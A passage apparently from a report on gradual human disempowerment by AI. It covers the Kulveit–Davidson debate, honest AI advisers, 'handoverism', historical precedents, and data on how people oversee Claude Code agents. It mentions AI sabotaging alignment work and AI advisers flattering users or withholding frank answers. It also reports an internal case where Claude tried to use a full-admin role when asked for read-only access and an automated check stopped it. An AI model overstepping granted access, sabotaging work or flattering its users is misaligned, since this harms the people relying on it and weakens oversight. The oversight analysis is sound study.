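The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to mean roughly that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wishes without doing anything terrible. He thinks people could gradually lose control to such systems. He agrees that gradual loss would require misalignment if "aligned" instead means doing what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection. Davidson replied that even Kulveit's weaker kind of alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual loss than about power-seeking AI, so they disagree about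 more than the definition.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay half-aligned for long. Developers could have millions of AI systems work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. If the systems were roughly trustworthy, they would make their successors more trustworthy. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would come from power-seeking AI, and explaining it would no longer require a gradual loss of control. Krueger answers that a company may know how to align a model and still not do it, because the aligned version costs more or performs worse and customers would go elsewhere.

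Davidson also tried to write the strongest version of the story he was criticising. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell systems that don't seek power but are slightly misaligned. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use these systems, even though by the end they return very little value to their users and spend more than 99% of the resources on things nobody cares about. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and prefer AI that plays the problem down. Davidson found the story coherent but thought such a large cultural change was unlikely, because such changes often happen as older generations die, and he expects people in that future to live very long lives.

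Even if gradual loss isn't a separate danger, it could make misaligned AI more dangerous by making the economy less dependent on people. One commenter on Davidson's post observed that people might survive fairly serious misalignment as long as the economy couldn't run without them, since even an AI system with bad aims would have to keep its workers alive.

### Honest advisers

Comments on the original paper contain a simpler argument against it. Anyone with a capable and honest AI adviser could ask where a proposed change in how a company or government runs would lead. If the answer was that people could no longer overrule the machines, board members could vote against the change. If some organisations went ahead anyway, others could take them to court, and voters could replace a government that allowed it. This wouldn't require a broad agreement, because all these people would be protecting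 their own power. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

The argument is persuasive for obvious disasters that would hurt the person asking, but weaker when the adviser's answer is unwelcome. Leaders can already choose good advisers, and someone replying to Davidson asked why so many choose bad ones. Davidson considered a scenario in which AI companies stop giving frank answers on certain subjects because the answers make the companies look bad, and customers don't complain because they like being flattered. He found this "more convincing than I expected", but he also thought that AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

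Good advice may also have to reach nearly everyone whose decisions affect the outcome. If half the governments in an AI race ask their advisers how to end it and the other half ask how to win, the race continues. Climate scientists have advised governments honestly for decades, and governments have still done less than the advice called for. The honest-adviser argument works best when one person's refusal is enough to stop a change, as when a majority shareholder won't approve a reorganisation.

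An AI adviser might also be honest about the problem but have rules that stop it from helping to solve it. In the comments, Kulveit joked about someone whose AI confirms that people are losing control and says that only a massive reform of government would stop this. The AI then says it can't help to destabilise the government, because other AI systems loyal to the state are monitoring it, and offers mental health advice instead.

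### Whom an institution's AI serves

Kulveit developed the objection in a follow-up post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Suppose everyone gets an AI representative that is loyal to them. Companies and governments will also have AI, and theirs will probably be more powerful because they can pay for more computing. Today, someone who sues a large company faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are still people, and a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. With AI on both sides, the person's cheap model would argue against the most expensive one available.

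AI could also make the company itself more capable. The company now relies on thousands of employees who misunderstand each other and lose information. Copies of one AI system could share everything, while millions of personal representatives, each serving someone with different wishes, would find it harder to act together. Kulveit thinks personal AI would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens. A commenter on the post proposed a system closer to that, in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful representative and the representatives debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. This would deal with the inequality, provided the government also kept its own AI to the same limit.

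Kulveit also argues that the government's AI could serve either the state as a whole or particular people, and that both would be bad. If it serves the state as a whole, no particular person directs it, and officials end up approving whatever it produces, much as British governments act in the name of a monarch who has little say. If it serves particular people, such as the president, they gain powers that no president of a republic has had, and the country moves towards personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

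A hypothetical housing ministry uses AI to draft every rule, and the minister signs them. The AI is honest, obeys the law and follows the ministry's instruction to reduce the backlog of tenants' appeals. It drafts a rule that cuts the time limit for an appeal from 60 days to 14. Neither side has discussed this example, but their arguments suggest how each would interpret these steps.

| Step | Davidson and the honest-adviser argument | Kulveit and Krueger |
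|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts the rule. | Nothing is lost. A better drafter gets the minister more of what the minister wants. | Nothing is lost yet, but the instructions mention the backlog and not the tenants. |
| The minister asks a personal AI adviser what the rule will do. | Control is kept. The adviser warns that many tenants will miss the deadline. | The warning helps only if the minister would rather hear it than announce a smaller backlog before an election. |
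| The minister refuses to sign. | Control is kept. The ministry's AI restores the 60 days. | The next draft makes the appeal form harder to complete. The minister can reject drafts, but the target stays. |
| The minister tries to change the AI's instructions. | Control is kept, because people with formal power would have insisted on being able to do this. | If the ministry's own systems must approve the change, the minister has already lost control. If the minister can make it alone, tenants have lost a safeguard against the minister. |
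| Tenants vote against the government or sue. | Control is kept. Their own AI helps them to build a case. | They face a stronger AI system, in courts that the same state runs. |

The two sides agree about the drafting and disagree most clearly about the instructions. A minister who can refuse every rule but can't change the target has nominal control and only a little effective control. Davidson is probably right that ministers would notice this and object. Whether they would succeed depends on how the ministry set up the system. Making the AI more obedient doesn't settle which people it should obey.

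Other arrangements lie between the two that Kulveit rejects. A parliamentary committee could have the sole power to change the instructions, in public, after hearing from tenants. The AI would then answer to a procedure that no minister or ministry controlled. Most democracies already divide power over armies and budgets in this way. The arrangement would work only if the committee understood what the instructions did and the government accepted the committee's decisions. Aligned AI could help the committee understand the instructions much more than it could help get the government to accept the decisions.

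In this case, Davidson could also be right and the tenants could still lose everything they lose in the gradual story. If the minister keeps full control and no longer needs the tenants' votes, humans are still in charge of housing. Davidson would call that concentration of power, and he did not intend his criticism to make it sound acceptable.

### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat handing decisions over to AI as a bad result. Davidson objects that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better on every count. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks a handover could even increase people's control in the sense that matters to him, because more of what they wanted would happen. For example, voters who want cheap housing would get their way if an AI-run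 ministry built it after human ministers had failed for thirty years. His case for a handover is conditional on strong evidence that the AI is aligned.

By late 2026, critics were calling the more ambitious version of this idea "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes visiting San Francisco that autumn and finding that many people in AI considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has written that he would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned.

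Teslo's main objection is about self-determination, so it would stand even if they could. In a handover, people would be the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. Adults generally resent someone who runs their lives without asking, even if that person does it well, and many would resent it more if they could never remove that person.

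Davidson's comparison with a child supports Teslo's position more than his own. Parents decide for a ten-year-old because the child will grow up and take over, and a court can remove the child from parents who abuse their position. After a permanent handover, people would never take over again, and no court could intervene. But Teslo's objection is much weaker against a handover that people vote for and can cancel. In this report's terms, a handover of that kind would be delegation on a vast scale, whereas a permanent one would be disempowerment even if everyone were healthier and richer afterwards.

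It is unclear how many people want a permanent handover of control to AI. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one newcomer's impression, not a survey result. Others may expect a handover without wanting it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. Ball said people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

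Company leaders publicly reject the idea. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Days earlier, Axios had reported a common view inside Anthropic that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI must be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) replies in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people.

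Rejecting a handover of control to AI is easier than describing an alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every alternative proposed so far, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. Whether a handover that people could cancel would be stable depends largely on how much keeping the power to cancel it sets countries back. If it sets them back only once, they could let AI run their housing ministries and still take them back. If it slows their growth every year, for example from 30% to 25%, they will steadily fall behind countries that give up that power.

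## What the history of everyday technologies shows

Countries felt the same pressure to keep up with their rivals when steam power, railways and electricity were new, so history offers some evidence about the gradual account, particularly the idea that technologies change institutions mostly through ordinary use. On this view, people adopt a technology because it helps with the job at hand, and some years later authority has moved from one group to another without anyone deciding that it should. Historians have looked for this pattern in the use of the clock, the office file and the electric motor.

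### The clock

Before factories, many English manufacturing workers decided for themselves when to work. In *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967), the historian E. P. Thompson calls this habit task-orientation, because the length of the day depended on the job. According to his diary from 1782 and 1783, a Halifax weaver who also farmed might weave eight or nine yards of cloth on a rainy day, but he wove only about two on the day his cow calved. Many trades also kept "Saint Monday", a customary day off. In the 1830s and 1840s, potters spent much of Monday and Tuesday drinking, then worked 14 and sometimes 16 hours a day until Saturday.

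Most English parishes probably had a church clock by 1600, but working life changed when employers began to buy labour by the hour. Around 1700, the Crowley Iron Works governed its workers with a rulebook of more than 100,000 words. A monitor recorded, to the minute, when each day worker came and went. Workers owed thirteen and a half hours a day, not counting any time they spent smoking, singing or reading the news. Crowley learned that some clerks were using slow clocks for the start of work and fast ones for the end. A new rule made the monitor's clock the only valid one, and the warden had to keep the watch locked up.

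Some later mill owners cheated their workers by changing the clocks. A witness from Dundee recalled that managers put the factory clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and that workers were afraid to carry a watch. At another mill, the master confiscated the only watch among the workers because its owner had told the others the time.

Thompson describes the result over three generations of factory workers. Employers taught the first generation that time mattered, the second formed committees to campaign for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. Workers could no longer decide when they worked, but they had gained some say over how long they worked and for what pay. In 1847, Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day.

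Employers brought this about with fines, bells and bonuses as well as clocks, and preachers and schools helped them. The pottery owner Josiah Wedgwood introduced the first recorded system of clocking in, but his potters apparently returned to many of their old ways once he was no longer there to watch them. Thompson heard of a few barrel-makers who still kept Saint Monday in 1967.

Other scholars think Thompson made too much of the factory. Historians have since found that English towns ran markets, church services and some work by the clock well before the Industrial Revolution. In *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time*, Birth (2022) argues that Thompson's account is incomplete, partly because Thompson misunderstood how pre-industrial societies thought about time. Birth gives credit and capital a larger part in the change.

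If people had lived by clocks for centuries and still took Mondays off, ordinary use of a technology is not enough to shift authority. Someone with power over wages had to use the clock to do that. Yet workers also wanted their own clocks. In parts of Sussex, groups of twenty people each paid five shillings a week for twenty weeks, which bought one £5 timepiece a week, and drew lots for it. These purchases caused no more alarm than a chatbot subscription does, while the fight over the working day was bitter and very public.

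### The office file

Until about 1850, the owner of an American firm could usually run it by talking to people and writing letters. Railways were too large and fast to run this way. In *The Control Revolution* (1986), the sociologist James Beniger argues that steam power caused a "crisis of control", because goods and trains moved faster than people could keep track of them. In October 1841, two passenger trains on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people. In response, the company set out who answered to whom and required regular reports.

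In *Control through Communication* (1989), JoAnne Yates traces the use of such methods in manufacturing from 1850 to 1920. Typewriters and carbon paper made copies cheap. Firms had previously kept copies of their letters in bound books, in order of date, but the vertical files that spread from the 1890s let a clerk pull out everything on one subject. A manager who could compare costs across a dozen departments no longer had to rely on each foreman's account of them.

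Yates studied several firms, including the explosives maker Du Pont. Henry du Pont, who ran it until 1889, wrote much of its correspondence by hand. Three cousins took over in 1902 and built a far larger company, which salaried managers ran through standard reports. Across American industry, foremen lost much of their freedom to hire people and set the pace of work. Shareholders kept their votes, but the people who wrote and read the reports knew what was happening in the company. In this report's terms, some effective control moved to managers while nominal control stayed with the owners.

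Office paperwork fits the idea of unremarkable use better than the clock does, because few people saw a filing cabinet as a threat. Workers did object when managers stood over them to collect information. In 1911, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army workshop in Massachusetts, went on strike over timing by stopwatch, and Congress later stopped paying for such studies in government workshops. But the change to paperwork did not always begin quietly either. The Western Railroad, for example, reorganised because of a fatal crash.

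### The electric motor

In steam-powered factories, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. When owners bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), explains that the big gains came later, when each machine got its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings.

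The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920. Owners had good reason to wait, because a steam-driven factory that still made money was not worth tearing down.

David wrote about productivity and said little about authority. The engineers who planned the new factory layouts probably gained some authority, since workers on a production line have to keep up with it. Factories that bought their electricity came to depend on an outside supplier, but small workshops became more independent because they could now have power without their own engine. Factory electrification is therefore strong evidence that institutions take decades to reorganise around a technology, but weak evidence about who gains authority when they do.

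The history of everyday technologies may also explain why the changes they bring are easy to overlook. Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *Engines of Power* that theories of military innovation mostly deal with narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. They think steam engines, electricity and computers, which have uses almost everywhere, arguably changed warfare more.

### Aims that change to fit the tools

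In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner argues that in large technical systems people often change their goals to suit their tools. He calls this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". One of his examples is the speed-reading course. People read for many reasons, including to think, but a course that measures words per minute makes speed the purpose. A city that came to care more about its count of reported burglaries than about burglary itself, as in Christiano's scenario, would be another example of reverse adaptation.

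In Winner's account, people still want things and make decisions, but they apply workshop standards, above all efficiency, to parts of life where they would once have thought them out of place.

Thompson's third generation of workers went on strike for time and a half, though their forebears had defended Saint Monday, the custom of taking Mondays off. This suggests that workers' goals had changed, but people strike for what they think they can win, and these workers might still have preferred to have Mondays off. Winner offers no good way to tell a changed goal from a lowered expectation. The difference matters for AI because people who have only lowered their expectations would take control back if they got the chance.

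Winner also complains that scholars study "jazzy topics", such as supersonic aircraft, and treat technologies that arrived decades ago as beyond question. In later work, Winner says that people "willingly sleepwalk" through changes to the conditions of their lives. The historian David Edgerton made a similar complaint and based a method on it. *The Shock of the Old* (2006) studies technologies by when people used them rather than when someone invented them. For example, the German army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than half a million horses. A history of AI like this would pay less attention to the release of new models and more to how organisations use old ones, such as a tax office using a five-year-old model. Edgerton's method also gives some support to sceptics of the gradual account, because it shows how long people keep using older alternatives.

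Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, explained why large systems become hard to change. A young power system is fairly easy to shape. As it grows, engineers build careers on it, investors sink money into it, and legislators write laws around it. Hughes called the result technological momentum. Car-dependent American cities are an example, since a city that has spread out for drivers can't easily become compact again. A system with momentum can still change, but it takes much more effort than it would have at the start.

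### Competition and the open door

The medieval historian Lynn White wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. Allan Dafoe, who was leading Google DeepMind's work on frontier safety and governance, answered in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group gains wealth or military strength by using it, the rest must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

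Dafoe thinks many historians miss this because they study events too closely. Someone who reads the minutes of a meeting sees people arguing and choosing, and rarely sees a war, while someone who compares centuries sees trends that nobody chose. Dafoe compares scholars who study these long trends to a person who notices that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead but can't say why. People who study wind and ripples would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, though they could fairly ask for a mechanism. Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism, which can work in peacetime because much of its effect comes from people anticipating defeat.

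Dafoe takes one of his examples from Hughes. Britain had many small, local electricity suppliers, which suited its tradition of local government. Dafoe says this arrangement lasted until the Second World War, when it became too expensive and the country adopted a national grid. That date is too late, because Parliament voted for the grid in 1926 and it was operating by the mid-1930s. The First World War, which left munitions factories short of power, is a more likely cause, but it had ended eight years before the vote. Ordinary concern about cost must have been a large part of the reason.

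*Why do we need social singularity?* argues against technological determinism using the idea that a new technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it. The historian Alex Roland defends this idea in *War and Technology* (2016). In his view, people make a choice when they invent something and another when they adopt it. In modern times, those who want a technology can also pay others to invent it, as governments do when they fund weapons research.

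Roland and Dafoe can both be right, because the freedom to refuse depends on who is choosing. A weaver could refuse to work by the mill's clock only by giving up the wage. A mill owner who cut hours alone risked losing business to other mills. Parliament could cut hours in every British mill at once, so no British owner could gain an advantage over another by keeping longer hours. Owners warned that foreign mills would take the trade, but the British cotton industry kept growing for decades, which suggests that competition limited their choices less than they had believed.

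Dafoe accepts that military competition has weakened in modern times. His interviewer pointed out that fear of invasion has little influence on housing policy in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe also suspects that claims that early choices lock in a technology are often exaggerated. For instance, more investment in electric cars a century ago would probably not have kept them ahead of petrol cars for long. Momentum might help to preserve a law that keeps human judges in court, but on Dafoe's account the law would last only as long as its drawbacks weren't too great.

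### The British crown

The British monarchy is a well-known case of keeping nominal control for centuries after losing effective control. Kulveit, in reply to Davidson, used the tax office as an example. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. At first, the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to the money.

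A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings lost power through war, execution and the fear of both, rather than quietly. The main dates partly support each side.

| Date | What happened | What it did to royal power |
|---|---|---|
| 1649 | Parliament's side, having won a civil war, executed Charles I. | It abolished the monarchy for eleven years. |
| 1688–89 | William of Orange invaded, James II fled, and Parliament set terms for the new king and queen. | The crown could no longer raise taxes or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. |
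| 1708 | Queen Anne refused to approve a bill. | No monarch has refused one since, although no law removed the right. |
| 1760 | George III gave up the income from the crown's lands for a fixed yearly sum. | The crown depended more on Parliament for money. |
| 1834–35 | William IV dismissed the government and appointed another, which kept losing votes in Parliament and resigned within months. | The king could no longer keep a government that Parliament opposed. |

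Kings lost power by violence first, and their later, peaceful losses may have depended on it. In the commenter's view, later kings yielded peacefully because they knew that Charles I and, in France, Louis XVI had been executed. The AI equivalent would be AI systems overthrowing some governments by force and the rest then surrendering, which is much closer to the conventional takeover scenario than to a gradual loss of control.

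Fear of execution explains only part of the table. The royal veto lapsed through disuse. After several generations without one, a monarch who tried it would have caused a constitutional crisis, even though the wording of the law had not changed. William IV had every formal right to choose his ministers, but learned how little power this gave him only when he used it. Long wars with France after 1689 also made the crown need Parliament's taxes every year, and the people who could supply them gained power. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar shift in power if governments come to rely on AI companies for revenue.

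Another reader of Davidson's post doubted that medieval kings had ever had the power their titles implied. Kings depended on their nobles, who needed a king to settle disputes among themselves but could remove one who became too unpopular. The crown therefore started with less control than the legal documents suggest, and lost less of it.

The precedent is good evidence that offices and ceremonies can outlast the power behind them, and that people may not discover the power is gone until they try to use it. It doesn't show that a ruler would lose power without any threat of force, which is what Davidson and Kulveit disagree about.

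### Giving up a technology

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan, which turned away from guns after using them widely in its civil wars. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. In Dafoe's account, the country lost the technology altogether.

Japan's shoguns restricted gun production, and Japanese guns fell far behind European ones, but guns did not disappear. Gunsmiths went on making some matchlocks for the government, and many farmers kept guns to scare animals away from their crops. The restrictions were possible because one government could control the gunsmiths, the country was at peace internally, and the sea kept stronger armies away.

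The last condition failed in 1853, when the American Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand trade. He said he would return with more ships for an answer. Within fifteen years the old government had fallen, and its successors began learning all they could from Western industry. Japan had made a real choice and kept to it for about two centuries, but only until a much stronger outsider arrived.

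Countries did give up leaded petrol for cars, though drivers almost everywhere had used it for decades. The United States began to cut the lead in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Refiners had other ways to make petrol burn smoothly, and lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. Lead also poisoned children, and no country could get ahead of its rivals by continuing to use it, so countries that banned it faced no competitive pressure to reverse the ban.

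Most AI systems that take over decisions are more like guns in this respect, because people adopt them to keep up with rivals. Even if all the rivals agreed to give them up, doing so might take a long time. Removing leaded petrol from the world's cars took about half a century, even though there was a cheap substitute and plain evidence of harm.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Historians choose to write about technologies that mattered, so their books don't show how often an everyday technology moves authority from one group to another. Suppose that 1,000 devices came into everyday use and 20 of them had this effect. Someone could read an excellent book about each of the 20 without learning that the rate was only 2%. The rate is probably much higher for technologies that spread into nearly every kind of work, as electricity did and AI is doing, but there have been too few of those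 to support a confident estimate.

A more serious problem is that every earlier system needed people to run it. Crowley's clock was no use without an honest clerk, and the rulebook contains long complaints about dishonest ones. Filing systems needed many typists. Trading programs like those in the 2010 crash and computerised public offices have removed some of these people, but none of the older technologies could do both the clerk's job and the worker's. History therefore can't show what happens to an institution that runs without either. For the same reason, it is not very reassuring that earlier generations always found new work and new ways to bargain.

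In all these cases, authority also passed from some people to others. Mill owners gained it from weavers, managers from foremen, and ministers from kings. Some of the losers suffered badly, but people still made the decisions, and others could vote against them, strike or rebel. The cases are better precedents for the concentration of power that worries Davidson than for a world in which nobody is in charge. The outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe would also require authority to pass from a small group of people to no people at all, and the history of these technologies contains no example of that.

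History still supports a weaker form of the gradual account. Authority can shift substantially while the law stays the same, as it did with the royal veto and in Du Pont's offices. Ordinary use makes such shifts easier, though some of the largest also needed a crash, a war or an employer determined to impose them. People who lose authority rarely get the old arrangement back, but they can win better terms, especially when one body can bind all the competitors. English mill workers took three generations to start striking for overtime pay, and they could strike because the mills could not run without them.

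## Do people keep checking the AI they use every day?

Firms that use AI may come to need people mainly to check its output, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such oversight to make up a growing share of jobs. How much control this gives people depends on whether they still check carefully after a system has worked well for months. Psychologists studied this question for decades before chatbots existed and mostly found that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

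In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described plants where engineers automate everything they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. But even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand also gets worse at it, yet will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator must also judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, even though the company probably bought it because it does the job better than the operator.

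Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found complacency in experts as well as beginners. People missed more faults when they had other work at the same time, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented this. The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. For example, a pharmacist might dispense the dose shown on the screen without noticing that the patient is a child.

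A system can become safer even as the people checking it catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose a machine makes a mistake in 1 case in 100 and the person watching it catches 60% of them, so 4 mistakes get through in every 1,000 cases. If a better machine makes a mistake in 1 case in 1,000 and the person, now bored, catches only 10% of them, fewer than 1 gets through in every 1,000 cases. The system is safer overall, but the person contributes much less to its safety.

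An April 2026 report by MIT's Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future covered more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The working group found no consistent pattern in how the skills workers needed had changed. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (October 2026) presents the study alongside the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but the findings concern job duties. They don't show that workers lost influence or that they supervised the systems well.

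### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before each action by default. Users could instead let an automated check decide which actions were safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two. A research firm recruited 1,053 professional testers, telling them it was running a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, but the firm recorded the answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

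The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the check did equally well throughout. Part of that drop may be because testers who approve everything quickly get through more requests, so they make up a larger share of those who get that far. But we would also expect a drop from Bainbridge's account.

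The check stopped 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people stopped. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A firm that used both the check and a person would stop 943 of these commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the check alone, so the person adds about 0.6 percentage points. People stopped 13.6% of the commands overall, so if their mistakes were unrelated to the check's, they should have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They stopped only 6. The numbers are small, but the commands the check misses also seem unusually hard for people to spot, which would make a person a poor backup.

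This gives a firm a good reason to remove the person. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous and that a programmer takes five seconds to answer each one. Without the check, the firm pays for about 100 hours of its programmers' time for every dangerous command they stop. With the check, it pays for about 2,400 hours for every dangerous command they stop that the check would have missed. That is more than a year of one person's work, so keeping the person is worth the money only if the average missed command would cost the firm more than a year's salary.

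A firm that replaces human approval with the check lets through 11% of dangerous commands instead of 86%, and its programmers get their time back. The purchasing manager in the earlier example, by contrast, saved money by accepting more mistakes. It is hard to think of an argument that would persuade a manager to refuse the check. But the programmers would then see much less of what the agent does, and seeing what a system does is the first part of oversight.

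The calculation also leaves out some benefits of reading commands. Programmers who read them, even inattentively, learn something about how the agent works, and they might notice a kind of mistake that the designers of the check never considered. The experiment used only clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure these benefits.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in people letting it run for longer. The company reports that, among its team and business customers, those who use the check complete about 25% more batches of code changes. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and a programmer who could lose a month's work might read more carefully.

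Records of real use suggest that many programmers don't read carefully either. They approve 97% of permission requests, though a perfect reviewer would also approve most of them, because most commands are safe. Their settings are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Many people had therefore stopped checking before Anthropic changed the default.

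Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved the AI's actions and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which method to use and an AI model graded the harm.

In August, Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans, with large business customers to follow. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when a mistake could do serious damage to live systems. Users can change a setting to go back to approving each action, but people who did this in the experiment stopped about one dangerous command in seven. The right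 to approve each action gives most users much more nominal control than effective control.

Firms could try to make their reviewers more attentive. Some airport baggage scanners occasionally show staff a fake image of a weapon, which gives them something to find and tests whether they notice it. A software firm could plant fake dangerous commands in the same way, and would at least learn how good its reviewers were. A legal duty to keep a human reviewer wouldn't by itself make that reviewer attentive. Even attentive reviewers may not stop enough dangerous commands to justify the time they spend. In the invented example, reviewers who caught three times as many of the commands that the check missed would still take about 800 hours to stop each one.

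### Whether oversight moves to a higher level

People who stop approving individual commands may be checking plans and results instead. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers more evidence for this interpretation. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. However, the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between two messages from the user.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and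 intervene when something goes wrong.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the same numbers more sceptically, as evidence that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They interrupt about 9% of turns, and many interruptions aren't about mistakes. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrected something, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they supply information or a correction in about 3% of turns.

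The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who reach 750 sessions are probably those the tool suits best. Inside Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have had less to correct, or they may have been watching less closely.

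How much people check also depends on how complex the task is. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds. People seem to be least involved where a mistake would be hardest to find, because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

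The best evidence that oversight has moved to a higher level is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject gave the agent more work with each instruction and got better results, so delegating more is evidently not always a sign of paying less attention. Novices achieved what they wanted, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge.

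But users can decide what an agent should do without noticing what it actually does. A user who rejects a plan may prefer another approach without having seen any danger in the first one. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role that had full administrative control of the account, and the automated check stopped it. A person who reviewed only the plan, which was to grant read-only access, would have had no reason to object. In this case, people could safely limit their oversight to the plan only because a program was checking Claude's actions.

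People using Claude Code therefore still mostly decide what they want, but interruption rates don't measure whether they would notice if the agent did something else. A better test would be to insert a serious mistake into the agent's work for experienced users who approve everything automatically, and count how many stop it in time. Rates of automatic approval will also be a weaker measure of trust from now on, because the new default applies to many people who never chose it.

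Software is also an easy case because a programmer can run the code, test it and undo most changes before customers see them. In medicine or law, checking work may take as much expertise as doing it. Even in programming, those who already knew the subject directed the agent best. People may lose that knowledge, or never gain it, if AI does the work they would have learned it from.

### Doctors working without the AI

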